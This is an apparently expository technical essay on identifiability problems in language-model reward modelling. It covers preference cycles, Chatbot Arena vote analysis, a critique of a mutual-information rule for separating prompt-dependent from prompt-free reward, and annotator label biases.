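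An example from Xing shows why the remainder matters. Its log-odds are in the proportions 1 to 1 to 5, taken here as 0.3 for a over b, 0.3 for a over d, and 1.5 for b over d. With equal weights, the fitted scores are 0.8 for a, 1.0 for b and 0 for d.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Difference between fitted scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| b over d | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
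| d over a | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sum around the loop | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The cyclic part makes up 31% of the total. Most annotators prefer a to b, yet the fitted scores rank b higher because b beats d by much more than a does. Bradley-Terry training also wrongly ranks b above a, with scores of about 0.76 for a, 0.90 for b and 0 for d.

The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If annotators compared a with b ten times as often as the other pairs, the least-squares fit would put a above b by 0.23. The loop sum would still be 1.5, because it depends only on the log-odds. Unlimited data therefore determine whether the preferences contain a cycle, but how the method divides the log-odds into two parts depends on the comparison frequencies.

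Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide the remainder into inconsistencies within triangles and those that appear only in longer loops. In their example, a group of gourmets cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. If the inconsistencies are mostly within triangles, the ranking may be reliable for items far apart in it but unreliable for close neighbours.

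In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a similar division into a neural preference model. The model outputs a score and a vector for each response, and calculates a cyclic term for each pair from the two vectors. This creates the same ambiguity as before, because adding g(a) − g(b) to the score difference and subtracting it from the cyclic term leaves every prediction unchanged. Their uniqueness theorem removes the ambiguity by requiring the cyclic term to average zero over all possible opponents.

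The network would meet this requirement if its vectors averaged zero. In a version trained from the language model Gemma-2B-it, the average was (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cyclic term may include some of the ordinary ranking. A developer would therefore be mistaken to read this term as a pure measure of circular preferences.

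They tested the hybrid model on artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. Three of the responses beat each other in a cycle, and the fourth beat all of them. Scores for single responses can get at most five of the six pairs right, but the hybrid model learned to predict nearly all of them. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the hybrid model scored 57.6% against 55.9% for a Bradley-Terry model when both used Gemma-2B-it, and 71.0% against 70.1% when both used Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are weak evidence that real preferences contain cycles, because removing the limit on vector length raised the score by 0.6 points in a version of the Llama-based model that used four-dimensional vectors instead of two-dimensional ones.

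### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles directly in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The competitors were the language models rather than individual responses, so the same pairs were compared often enough to estimate their log-odds. The dataset contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which were 31% of the votes, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, so each of the other 43 pairs adds an independent loop.

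The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the log-odds, measured by weighted squares. Some of this was bound to be noise, since a finite number of votes gives only an estimate of the log-odds. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated datasets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 95% of them had a share below 3.5%. A share of 4.2% or more was rare (p = 0.008), and a likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

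The votes are therefore hard to reconcile with a single score for each language model, but the departure is small. A vote can carry at most one bit, and the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. No single triangle of language models stood out, so the evidence comes from the total across all the loops.

How ties are counted affects the result. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 on the same pairs, and it disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few decisive votes. Changing the minimum number of decisive votes mattered less, with p = 0.046 for a minimum of 50 and p = 0.008 for a minimum of 200. The analysis also covers only the pairs selected for display on the website.

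The votes also combine many prompts and many people. Xing attributes cycles to people examining some comparisons more closely than others, but pooling can produce them too. Suppose three language models have scores of 4, 2 and 0 on half of the prompts and equal scores on the other half. The preferences under each prompt fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. But after pooling, the log-odds are 0.80 for the first model over the second, 0.80 for the second over the third, and only 1.05 for the first over the third, so they sum to 0.55 around the loop instead of 0. Xing's result is evidence against giving each language model one score for all prompts, but a reward model that takes the prompt as input could still fit the preferences under each one.

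## Rules that select one split

Every split D = u + v fits the labels equally well, so a developer who wants a single value of v must add a rule for choosing one. Different rules can give quite different values of v for the same reward model.

### Making the prompt-dependent term average zero

The most familiar rule requires u to average zero over prompts. Give each prompt x a weight w(x), with the weights summing to 1. Averaging both sides of D = u + v then gives

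v(a,b) = Σ w(x) D(x,a,b),

which is the average gap. Adding an offset c to u would change its average from 0 to c, so only c = 0 satisfies the rule and the split is unique. In the vaccine example, the gaps between the long and short explanations were 3, 1 and −1. Equal weights give v = 1 and u = (2, 0, −2).

Statisticians use the same rule in analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides an outcome into effects of single factors, called main effects, and interactions between factors. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show that without this rule, the same function can be divided in more than one way. For example, a function of two switches that outputs 1 only when both are on can be described as a pure AND interaction with no main effects, or as a main effect for each switch minus an OR interaction. Both descriptions give identical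 outputs, but only the second gives each switch an effect of its own. If every interaction must average zero along each factor, both reduce to the same description, which has two main effects and an exclusive-or term.

To find this form, Lengerich and colleagues repeatedly average an interaction along one factor, subtract that average from the interaction and add it to the main effect. They call this "mass-moving". A reward gap needs only one step. If v = 0 and u = (3, 1, −1), the average of u is 1, and moving it to v gives v = 1 and u = (2, 0, −2).

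If all pairs share the same prompt weights, the average gap v(a,b) is the average reward of a minus the average reward of b. Because it is a difference between single-response scores, it satisfies the cycle condition.

Another common convention picks a reference prompt x0 and sets u to zero there, so that v(a,b) = D(x0,a,b). The vaccine example did this by treating the plain question as neutral. This convention also satisfies the cycle condition if all pairs share the reference prompt, but v then depends entirely on the choice of x0.

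### The same free constant in dueling networks

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem when they designed networks to play video games. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network to estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The network outputs a value V(s) for the state and an advantage A(s,a) for each action, which are added to get Q. Adding a constant to V and subtracting it from every A leaves Q unchanged. Wang and colleagues call the sum "unidentifiable" and report that it performed poorly when they used it directly.

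Wang and colleagues considered two rules for splitting Q values into a value V and advantages A. Suppose three actions have Q values of 5, 3 and 1. The first rule subtracts the largest advantage from all of them, which gives V = 5 and A = (0, −2, −4), so V is the value of the best action. The second subtracts the average advantage, which gives V = 3 and A = (2, 0, −2). V is then no longer the value of the best action, but training is more stable because the advantages only need to change as fast as their average. They used the second rule in all their reported experiments. Both rules preserve the order of the Q values, so the choice doesn't affect which action looks best.

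Here v plays the role of V, with prompts in place of actions. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is defined independently as the expected future reward under a given policy, so we can ask how far V is from the correct value. The reward problem is harder because a pair-level term has no independent definition until someone supplies one.

### The objection to averaging

Mao and colleagues consider averaging and reject it. The version they discuss averages rewards rather than gaps, defining the prompt-free reward of a response as its average reward over the prompts that go with that response.

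In Mao and colleagues' main example, response a earns a reward of one million under prompts with a total probability of 0.001, which adds 1,000 to its average. Response b is better under almost all the other prompts, but a has a much higher average. They conclude that an average of rewards can't represent an overall preference.

They also object that rewards under different prompts may not be comparable, because of the prompt-level shift f(x). This is a problem when the two responses occur with different mixtures of prompts. Suppose a occurs with prompt x1 90% of the time and b only 40% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward under x1 changes no preference, but it raises the average reward for a by 9 and for b by only 4.

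Averaging gaps instead of rewards removes the second problem, because f(x) cancels within each gap before the averaging. The first problem remains. If the gap is one million under prompts with total probability 0.001 and −1 under all others, the average gap is about 999 in favour of a, even though b is the likely winner 99.9% of the time.

This matters more for some uses of v than for others. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably annotators prefer one response, not how much is at stake, so it does not identify the rare prompts that someone might want to count heavily because a bad answer would be dangerous. Large gaps are also the hardest to measure from labels. No realistic number of labels could distinguish a gap of 10, where the preferred response wins 99.995% of the time, from a gap of 20, where it wins 99.9999998% of the time, yet the second counts twice as much in the average gap.

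### Four random labels

Mao and colleagues therefore work with preference probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. They imagine drawing a prompt and a pair of responses from the data and then tossing four biased coins. Each coin gives a label, where 1 means that a wins:

- W has probability sigmoid(D), so it is the reward model's ordinary preference.
- W̃ has the average of sigmoid(D) over the prompts that go with the pair, so it is the preference of someone who sees the responses but not the prompt.
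- Z has probability sigmoid(u).
- Z̃ has probability sigmoid(v).

For the vaccine pair, with equally likely prompts and the split v = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Label | Request for detail | Plain question | Request for a summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.651 |
| W̃ | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Z | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| Z̃ | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

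The rule uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a yes-or-no label measures how unpredictable it is, from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely. The mutual information MI between two labels is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other. It is zero when the labels are independent.

Mao and colleagues impose two conditions. The first, MI(Z; W̃) = 0, means that the prompt-dependent label carries no information about the preference without a prompt. The second, MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W), means that the pair-level label carries the same amount of information about the full preference as about the preference without a prompt.

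The infinite offset described earlier satisfies both conditions. It makes Z always 1 and Z̃ always 0, and a constant has no mutual information with anything, so every term in the two conditions is zero. Mao and colleagues exclude this solution, which has H(Z) = 0, by choosing the split that maximises H(Z) among those that meet the conditions.

### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 states that the second condition holds whenever the prompt-free reward depends only on the response. In the table, Z̃ has the same probability under every prompt, so how often the two labels coincide depends only on the average probability of W, and W̃ has the same average. Both labels are 1 with probability 0.731 × 0.651 = 0.476, whether we pair Z̃ with W or W̃. Averaging over different response pairs preserves the equality.

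The argument holds for any value of v. With v = 3, the probability of Z̃ rises to 0.953 but still doesn't change with the prompt. Theorem 1 thus makes the problem easier to solve, but it also means that the second condition doesn't help select an offset, so the selection depends on the first condition and the entropy objective.

Theorem 2 gives a split that satisfies the first condition and attains the maximum entropy. It requires, for every pair,

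average over x of sigmoid(u(x,a,b)) = 1/2.

In other words, the preference probabilities from u alone, averaged over prompts, must favour neither response. W̃ can carry information about which pair of responses came up, but both values of Z are equally likely for every pair, so W̃ does not help predict Z and their mutual information is zero. Both values are also equally likely overall, so Z has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label. This proves that the split is optimal but does not rule out other optimal splits.

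Substituting u = D − v gives the equation for the pair-level term:

average over x of sigmoid(D(x,a,b) − v(a,b)) = 1/2.

We call the equation's solution the logistic centre of the gaps. Each pair and choice of prompt weights has exactly one. Raising v lowers every term in the average, so the left-hand side falls steadily from nearly 1 when v is very negative to nearly 0 when v is very large, and it crosses one half once.

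### Finding the centre by binary search

The equation has no general formula for v, but halving an interval finds it quickly. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, no gap can be larger than r_max − r_min in either direction, so the centre lies between r_min − r_max and r_max − r_min. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take the midpoint of the interval as a trial value of v.
2. Subtract it from the gap under every prompt, apply the sigmoid, and average the results.
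3. If the average is above one half, the trial value is too low, so make it the new lower end. Otherwise make it the new upper end.
4. Stop when the interval is narrower than a chosen error, and return its midpoint.

For example, a pair might have a gap of 3 under one prompt and 0 under three others, all equally weighted, with rewards between 0 and 4. The search starts with the interval from −4 to 4. At v = 0 the average is 0.613, which is more than 0.5, so the centre is above 0. The average is 0.272 at v = 2, 0.422 at v = 1 and 0.514 at v = 0.5, so the centre lies between 0.5 and 1. Ten steps reduce the interval to a width of 0.008 around the answer, 0.57. The procedure uses only the existing reward model and doesn't require training a second network.

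Mao and colleagues describe v on their poster as the preference without a prompt. The centre always matches this description in sign, but usually not in size. At v = 0, the left-hand side of the equation is the average probability that a wins, so the centre is positive exactly when a wins more than half the time on average. In the vaccine example the centre is 1, which by itself would mean a 73% chance for the long response, but the average chance is 65%. A developer who wanted v to reproduce that 65% would have to set it to log(0.651/0.349), or 0.62, which would be yet another convention.

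### Mean, median and logistic centre

Each of the three centres minimises an average loss on the leftover u. The loss is u² for the mean, |u| for the median, and log cosh(u/2) for the logistic centre, where cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. The logistic case follows from the identity sigmoid(t) = 1/2 + tanh(t/2)/2. By this identity, the sigmoid terms average one half exactly when the values of tanh(u/2) average zero, which happens at the minimum because tanh is the derivative of log cosh.

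Statisticians know this cost as the log-cosh loss. Saleh and Saleh (2022), in *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning*, show that log cosh(t) is close to t²/2 for small t and close to |t| − log 2 for large t. The centre therefore behaves like a mean when the gaps lie close together and more like a median when they are far apart. In one of their examples, 24 numbers lie between −2.80 and 3.07 and one outlier is 20.50. The mean is 0.73, the median is −0.23 and the log-cosh estimate is −0.06. The mean also had three times the standard error, 0.84 against 0.28, which matters for reward gaps because a developer can evaluate only a sample of prompts. (Their estimator uses tanh(u) instead of tanh(u/2), so it equals the logistic centre of the doubled data, divided by two.)

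The next table shows how an outlier affects a pair with five equally likely prompts. Four of the gaps are −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the fifth varies.

| Fifth gap | Mean | Median | Logistic centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | about 200,000 | 0 | 0.16 |

In the case where the gap is one million with probability 0.001 and −1 otherwise, the logistic centre is −0.998. Its sign matches the preference under almost all prompts, so the objection to averages does not apply to this rule.

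Mao and colleagues describe v as a "weighted average" of the gaps. Each gap's weight is proportional to w(x) tanh(|u|/2)/|u|, which shrinks as the gap moves away from the centre. With gaps of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the prompt with the gap of 3 counts 71% as much as each of the others. A gap 10 units from the centre counts about a fifth as much as one right next to it.

This robustness has two drawbacks. The first is that rescaling the gaps does not rescale the centre by the same factor. When three gaps are 0 and the fourth is 0.3, 3 or 30, the logistic centre is 0.075, 0.57 or 0.69 respectively, while the mean is always a quarter of the fourth gap. The logistic centre never exceeds log 2, however large the fourth gap becomes. So if a reward model's gaps are all three times too large, its pair-level terms will not simply be three times too large.

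The other drawback is the cycle condition. Suppose that under three equally likely prompts, response a gets rewards of 3, 3 and 0, response b gets 0, 3 and 0, and response d gets 0 every time.

| Pair | Gaps | Mean | Median | Logistic centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| b over d | 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| d over a | −3, −3, 0 | −2 | −3 | −2.16 |
| Sum around the loop | | 0 | −3 | −0.48 |

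The total rewards here are ordinary single-response scores, but no single-response scores reproduce the logistic centres. A developer therefore could not subtract these pair-level terms from the reward and get another reward function. The mean rule avoids this problem, so neither rule is better for every purpose.

### The answer depends on the prompts

All three centres need weights for the prompts, and the weights can matter more than the choice of centre. The vaccine pair, for example, has gaps of 3, 1 and −1. If 80% of the requests are for detail and 10% are for each of the other two kinds of response, the logistic centre is 2.59 and the mean is 2.4. If 80% are for a summary instead, the logistic centre is −0.59 and the mean is −0.4. The reward model is the same in both cases, but v would indicate a strong bias towards the long response in the first and a mild bias towards the short response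 in the second.

Lengerich and colleagues make the same point about ANOVA, where an effect has meaning only relative to a data distribution. They recommend the true distribution but note that it has to be estimated, and they compare several simple estimates. Mao and colleagues also accept this dependence and define the prompt-free reward in terms of both the reward model and the data distribution.

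Their choice of distribution is P(x | a,b), the probability that x is the prompt given that the responses are a and b. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | a,b) = P(x) P(a,b | x) / P(a,b).

A developer can draw prompts from the whole dataset and weight each by the probability that it would have led to the two responses being compared. If a language model wrote both responses independently, a developer with access to the model can calculate this probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two responses.

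Responses usually fit their original prompt much better than any other, so this exact weighting puts almost all the weight on that prompt unless the dataset contains near-duplicates of it. Suppose each token of a 200-token response is on average 5% more probable under the original prompt than under some alternative. The whole response is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as probable, and a pair of such responses is about 300 million times as probable. When almost all the weight falls on the original prompt, the logistic centre almost equals the original gap, and u is close to zero there. Similarly, a reader of the two vaccine explanations isn't told the prompt but can infer most of it from the responses.

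### The weight on the original prompt

When a dataset's response probabilities are unavailable, Mao and colleagues use an approximation. They take K prompts, including the original, and give the original a fixed weight p and each of the others a weight of (1 − p)/(K − 1).

The table applies this to a gap of 3 under the original prompt and 0 under three others.

| Weight p | v | u under the original prompt | Chance that a wins according to v alone |
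|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 2.43 | 64% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3/4 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 92% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 95% |

At p = 1/4, all four prompts count equally, and most of the original gap appears to be due to the prompt. At p = 1, none of it appears to be. Mao and colleagues defend the p = 1 split as a pessimistic estimate. If the data link the responses to only one prompt, there is no evidence from other prompts that the preference depends on the prompt, so they treat the whole preference as prompt-free. This amounts to the reference-prompt convention with a different reference for each pair. It also removes the distinction the method was meant to draw, because choosing training comparisons with a small v becomes the same as choosing those with a small total gap.

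Once p exceeds one half, the other prompts have limited influence on v. Their terms in the average add up to something between 0 and 1 − p, so p × sigmoid(D − v) for the original prompt must lie between p − 1/2 and 1/2. It follows that v differs from the original gap, D, by less than log(1/(2p − 1)). This limit is 0.69 at p = 3/4 and 0.22 at p = 0.9, whatever the rewards under the other prompts and however many prompts there are. Increasing K gives a better sample of the other prompts but doesn't change their total weight. Mao and colleagues report neither p nor K among their experimental settings, so a reader cannot tell how close their values of v are to the original gaps.

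If a developer draws the other prompts at random from a large dataset, most will be unrelated to either response. For example, both vaccine explanations are useless answers to a request for a soup recipe, and human preferences between useless answers may be weak evidence of a bias towards length. The gap between the reward model's scores for two such answers is also an extrapolation, because training pairs rarely contain two off-topic responses.

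Finally, the formula that Mao and colleagues print for this weighted average (their Equation 17) doesn't match the rest of the method. It reads

p × sigmoid(D(original) − v) + Σ (1 − p)/(K − 1) × sigmoid(D(other)),

with v missing from the terms for the other prompts. The condition it is supposed to estimate, their Equation 10, subtracts v from the gap under every prompt. The difference is large. In the example above, the three other prompts each contribute sigmoid(0) = 1/2, so setting the printed expression to one half gives v = 3 for every positive p, and the weight has no effect at all. If the other gaps were 2 instead of 0, then at p = 1/4 their terms would already add up to 0.66. No value of v could bring the total down to one half, and the binary search would run to the top of its interval.

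The pseudo-code for the binary search subtracts the trial value v in every term of the average, as Equation 10 requires, so the omission is probably a misprint. Mao and colleagues had not released their code when they published the paper, and the text does not show which version they ran. A correct implementation subtracts v in every term.

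## Whether the mutual information rule has only one answer

Even once the prompts have weights, many splits can satisfy both information conditions and reach the same maximum entropy, so information theory alone may not determine v. The logistic centre is one of these splits, and choosing it takes an extra rule. Mao and colleagues call the split in their Theorem 2 "the optimal solution" to their problem, which suggests that there is only one.

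### What the conditions require

For each pair of responses, let q be the average of sigmoid(u) over prompts, which is the chance that the label Z is 1 for that pair. Let w be the average of sigmoid(D), which is the chance that W̃ is 1. The logistic centre is the value of v that makes q equal to 1/2.

The first condition, MI(Z; W̃) = 0, holds exactly when the two labels are independent. For two yes-or-no labels, this comes down to one equation:

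P(Z = 1 and W̃ = 1) = P(Z = 1) × P(W̃ = 1).

Mao and colleagues treat the coin tosses as independent for a given prompt and pair. The coin for W̃ has the same bias under every prompt, so the chance that both labels are 1 for a given pair is q × w. Averaging over pairs turns the equation into

average of (q × w) = (average of q) × (average of w).

In other words, q and w must have zero covariance across pairs. The condition doesn't require q to be one half, or even to be the same for every pair.

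The entropy of Z depends only on how often Z is 1 overall, which is the average of q. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when that average is 1/2. The remaining condition, MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W), does not restrict v, because by Theorem 1 it holds for any v.

This leaves two equations for the whole dataset but one free offset for each pair. A dataset of 10,000 pairs that share no responses therefore has 10,000 unknowns.

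Even the entropy equation can be empty. Suppose the dataset counts every pair in both orders, equally often and with the same prompt weights. Since u changes sign when the responses swap places, the value of q for (b,a) is 1 minus its value for (a,b). The two average 1/2 whatever v is, so every split has maximum entropy. The infinite offset that the entropy objective was meant to exclude is already impossible here, because u cannot be plus infinity in both orders and also change sign. Only the covariance equation remains, and it becomes

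average of (q − 1/2)(w − 1/2) = 0,

where the average needs to include each pair only once.

### Two pairs with the same gaps

In one example, two equally likely pairs share no responses, and each has total gaps of 3 and 1 under two equally likely prompts. For each pair, w = (0.953 + 0.731)/2 = 0.842.

| Split | v for pair 1 | v for pair 2 | q for pair 1 | q for pair 2 | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
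| Logistic centres | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Alternative | 0 | 4 | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0.500 |

In the alternative, u is (3, 1) for the first pair and (−1, −3) for the second. Z has an entropy of 1 bit in both rows because q averages one half. The mutual information is zero in both because w is the same for both pairs, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The equations also hold if both orders count. Since the pairs share no responses, the alternative also comes from single-response scores, with 4 for the first response of pair 2 and 0 for the other three.

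Under the logistic centres, the reward model has the same moderate bias in both pairs, but under the alternative split it has no bias in one pair and a very strong bias in the other.

Any v of the form 2 − t for the first pair and 2 + t for the second works equally well. With t = 10, the pair-level terms are −8 and 12. Under either prompt, Z is then 1 more than 99.98% of the time for the first pair and 0 more than 99.98% of the time for the second. Its entropy is still exactly 1 bit, but nearly all the diversity comes from which pair was drawn, although Mao and colleagues added the entropy objective "to ensure a diverse prompt-related preference". This is a finite version of their infinite offset, with one pair pushed up and the other down. The two terms still add up to the total gap, a requirement that Mao and colleagues suggest rules out such solutions.

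### Three pairs with different gaps

The example above relies on both pairs having the same w. If two pairs have different values of w and each counts in only one order, the two equations force q = 1/2 for both. But with three or more pairs and no shared responses, the equations always leave some freedom in the values of q.

For three equally likely pairs, we can move the three values of q away from 1/2 by amounts proportional to w2 − w3, w3 − w1 and w1 − w2. These amounts sum to zero, and they still sum to zero after we multiply each by its pair's w, so both equations hold. For each new q, we can find a v that produces it, because raising v lowers q continuously from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

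| Pair | Gaps under two prompts | w | Logistic centre | Alternative v | q under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.842 | 2 | 1 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 0.500 | 0 | 2.36 | 0.119 |
| 3 | −1, −3 | 0.158 | −2 | −3 | 0.690 |

The last column and w both average 0.5, and q × w averages 0.25, as independence requires. But pair 2 has moved from the middle of the ranking by v to the top. Mao and colleagues train first on comparisons with a small v, so under the alternative they would include pair 2 last of the three.

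In general, N pairs with no shared responses leave at least N − 2 free numbers, or N − 1 if both orders count.

### What the proof of Theorem 2 establishes

The proof first shows that every pair has a logistic centre, then checks that this choice of v gives zero mutual information and maximum entropy. The mutual information check requires the average of q × w, divided by the product of the averages of q and w, to equal 1. Setting q = 1/2 for every pair meets this condition, but so does any other choice for which q and w have zero covariance.

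No step in the proof of Theorem 2 shows that every optimum must have q = 1/2 for every pair. This doesn't follow from each pair having only one logistic centre. Theorem 2 therefore gives an optimum, and requiring q = 1/2 for every pair is a further convention. The paper's NeurIPS page lists no correction, and there appears to be no published reply on this point.

### The logistic centre and single-response scores

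The theorem has a second problem when the dataset contains loops. It states that suitable component rewards r1 and r2 exist, but the proof constructs only a term for each pair, and sometimes no scores for individual responses fit those terms.

Responses a, b and d from the previous section are such a case. Their gaps were (3, 0, 0) for a over b, (0, 3, 0) for b over d and (3, 3, 0) for a over d, with logistic centres of 0.84, 0.84 and 2.16. The first two centres add up to 1.68, not 2.16, so no r2 can make q equal to 1/2 for all three pairs, and the theorem's existence claim fails for this dataset.

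The mean gaps, 1, 1 and 2, do come from scores (2, 1 and 0). If both orders count and the pairs are equally likely, the mean split also satisfies every information condition with maximum entropy:

| Pair | v (mean gap) | q | q − 1/2 | w − 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.473 | −0.027 | 0.151 |
| b over d | 1 | 0.473 | −0.027 | 0.151 |
| a over d | 2 | 0.527 | 0.027 | 0.302 |

The products of the last two columns sum to zero. So in this example, averaging the gaps produces a genuine r2 that solves Mao and colleagues' problem, while their rule doesn't produce a genuine r2. The sum is exactly zero because these gaps are symmetric, so the mean will fail the test in some datasets.

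The reward model's total gaps come from ordinary scores, so the failure doesn't mean that its preferences are circular either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives another example. It subtracts a margin, which depends on the strength of the preference, from each reward gap, then divides by a scale. Around a loop the reward gaps cancel but the margins may not, so a cycle doesn't have to mean that the preferences contradict each other. With the logistic centre, the leftover amount instead comes from averaging after the sigmoid.

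The problem doesn't arise in datasets made of isolated pairs, but it can matter when annotators rank several responses to one prompt and the developer gives some weight to other prompts.

### The case for treating each pair separately

The best argument for the logistic centre is that it achieves Mao and colleagues' aim better than their equations do. They want u to contain no preference that is available without the prompt. In the two-pair alternative with v = 0 and 4, someone who knows the pair but not the prompt can guess Z correctly 84% of the time, so u still contains a good deal of such preference. MI(Z; W̃) does not measure this because W̃ is a single random label with the same distribution for both pairs.

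A stronger condition would require Z to be independent of the pair itself. Then q would be the same for every pair, and the entropy objective would make it 1/2. If both orders of a pair count, independence alone makes q equal 1/2, because q must equal 1 − q. Maximising the entropy of Z separately within each pair also gives 1/2. With any of these changes, the logistic centre becomes the only possible pair-level term, although loops can still prevent it from coming from single-response scores.

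Consistency also requires q = 1/2 if a rule must use only a pair's own gaps and prompt weights and solve the original problem for every possible dataset. When a dataset contains a single pair in a single order, maximum entropy requires q = 1/2. Since the rule uses no information about the rest of the dataset, it must give the same answer for that pair in a larger one.

The rule is also simple, and it treats pairs with the same gaps and weights alike, unlike the alternative with v = 0 and 4. It also preserves the symmetry between a and b. Mao and colleagues weight prompts by how likely they are given the two responses, regardless of which response wins, so that swapping the responses changes a probability p to 1 − p. These three properties are good reasons to prefer the logistic centre to an arbitrary offset for each pair, but not to prefer it to the mean gap, which has them too.

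Maximum entropy also does not mean that Z reveals as much as possible about the prompt. If a pair has a gap of 1 under every prompt, the logistic centre gives u = 0, so Z is a fair coin with a full bit of entropy and no information about the prompt. For a pair with equally weighted gaps of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the logistic centre is 0.57, and learning the prompt provides 0.19 bits about Z. Choosing v to maximise that information instead gives v = 1.72 and 0.24 bits. A developer could argue that either rule isolates what the prompt contributes.

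A developer can't find out which rule is right by training further on labels, even after fixing one component in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) proves that if a developer adds a fixed multiple of some score to the reward inside the Bradley-Terry loss, the newly learned reward equals the old one minus that addition, so the total stays the same. This requires a network flexible enough to learn the difference. In the two-pair example, a developer could fix r2 at scores that give v = 2 for both pairs, or at scores that give 0 and 4, and in either case training r1 would supply the rest of the same total.

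## Biases in the labels that act on a pair

In every split so far, both terms have counted as reward. Moving an offset between them changes the split but not the total, so a language model trained on the total behaves the same way. Now suppose that one of the terms describes a bias in how annotators label, such as favouring the response they read last or picking the longer one out of habit. The true reward gap is then only part of the log-odds, and moving an offset between the terms changes the reward itself.

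### Default, attention and true gap

In Xing's model, mentioned earlier, the log-odds are

D = h + k × T.

T is the true gap, the difference in reward that the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. The attention k, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default h is a lean towards one response for reasons other than its reward. All three can vary with the prompt and the pair.

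The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory. If an annotator weighs the benefit of choosing well against the cost of gathering information, the log-odds under the best strategy equal a prior lean plus the ratio of the payoff difference to that cost. Doubling the cost therefore halves the attention. Xing treats the formula as a working model of labels that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

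Suppose annotators choose a 73% of the time, so that D = 1. Here are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Default h | Attention k | True gap T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices reflect quality. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A habit of choosing a outweighs the better quality of b. | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Annotators miss most of a large difference. | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Annotators ignore quality altogether. | 1 | 0 | Any number |

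A standard reward model learns a gap of 1 in all four cases. In the second case, b is the better response, and annotators without the habit would choose a over b only 12% of the time.

The same construction works for a whole dataset. Choose any true reward R and any attention levels, and give each pair the default

h(x,a,b) = D(x,a,b) − k(x,a,b) × [R(x,a) − R(x,b)].

Adding k times the true gap to this default gives D, so the model predicts every preference probability correctly. Since R was arbitrary, the labels cannot rule out any reward if each pair can have its own default under each prompt.

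This is more damaging than the offset theorem, which leaves differences between prompts intact. Here, those differences remain intact only under restrictions, such as attention being 1 and a pair's default being the same under every prompt. Under these restrictions, replacing the request for a summary with the request for detail would raise the true gap for the earlier vaccine pair by 4, whatever the default.

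The choice of explanation also affects the trained language model. Under the standard RLHF objective with a penalty strength β of 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a over b by 2.7, while a gap of −2 multiplies them by 0.14. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version for annotators who favour some attribute of a response. Moving an amount c from the annotators' bias into the reward leaves the label probabilities unchanged but multiplies the model's odds of producing a response with the attribute, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). With β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, that factor is about 148, although a bias of 0.5 would only move an annotator's 50% chance of choosing the response with the attribute to 62%.

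Ferrara and colleagues tested the effect with 60 simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of first name, by an average of about 1 on the log-odds scale. They then trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model initially used both kinds of name equally often, but after training it used the favoured kind with probability 0.96.

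### Defaults that look like reward

Some defaults are differences between single-response scores. Suppose the three vaccine explanations have true rewards of 1 for the four paragraphs (a), 2 for the two sentences (b) and 0 for the single phrase (d). Annotators also habitually favour longer responses, which adds 2 to a, 0 to b and −1 to d. If attention is 1, the reward model learns the sums, 3, 2 and −1, and so ranks a above b, although b has the higher true reward.

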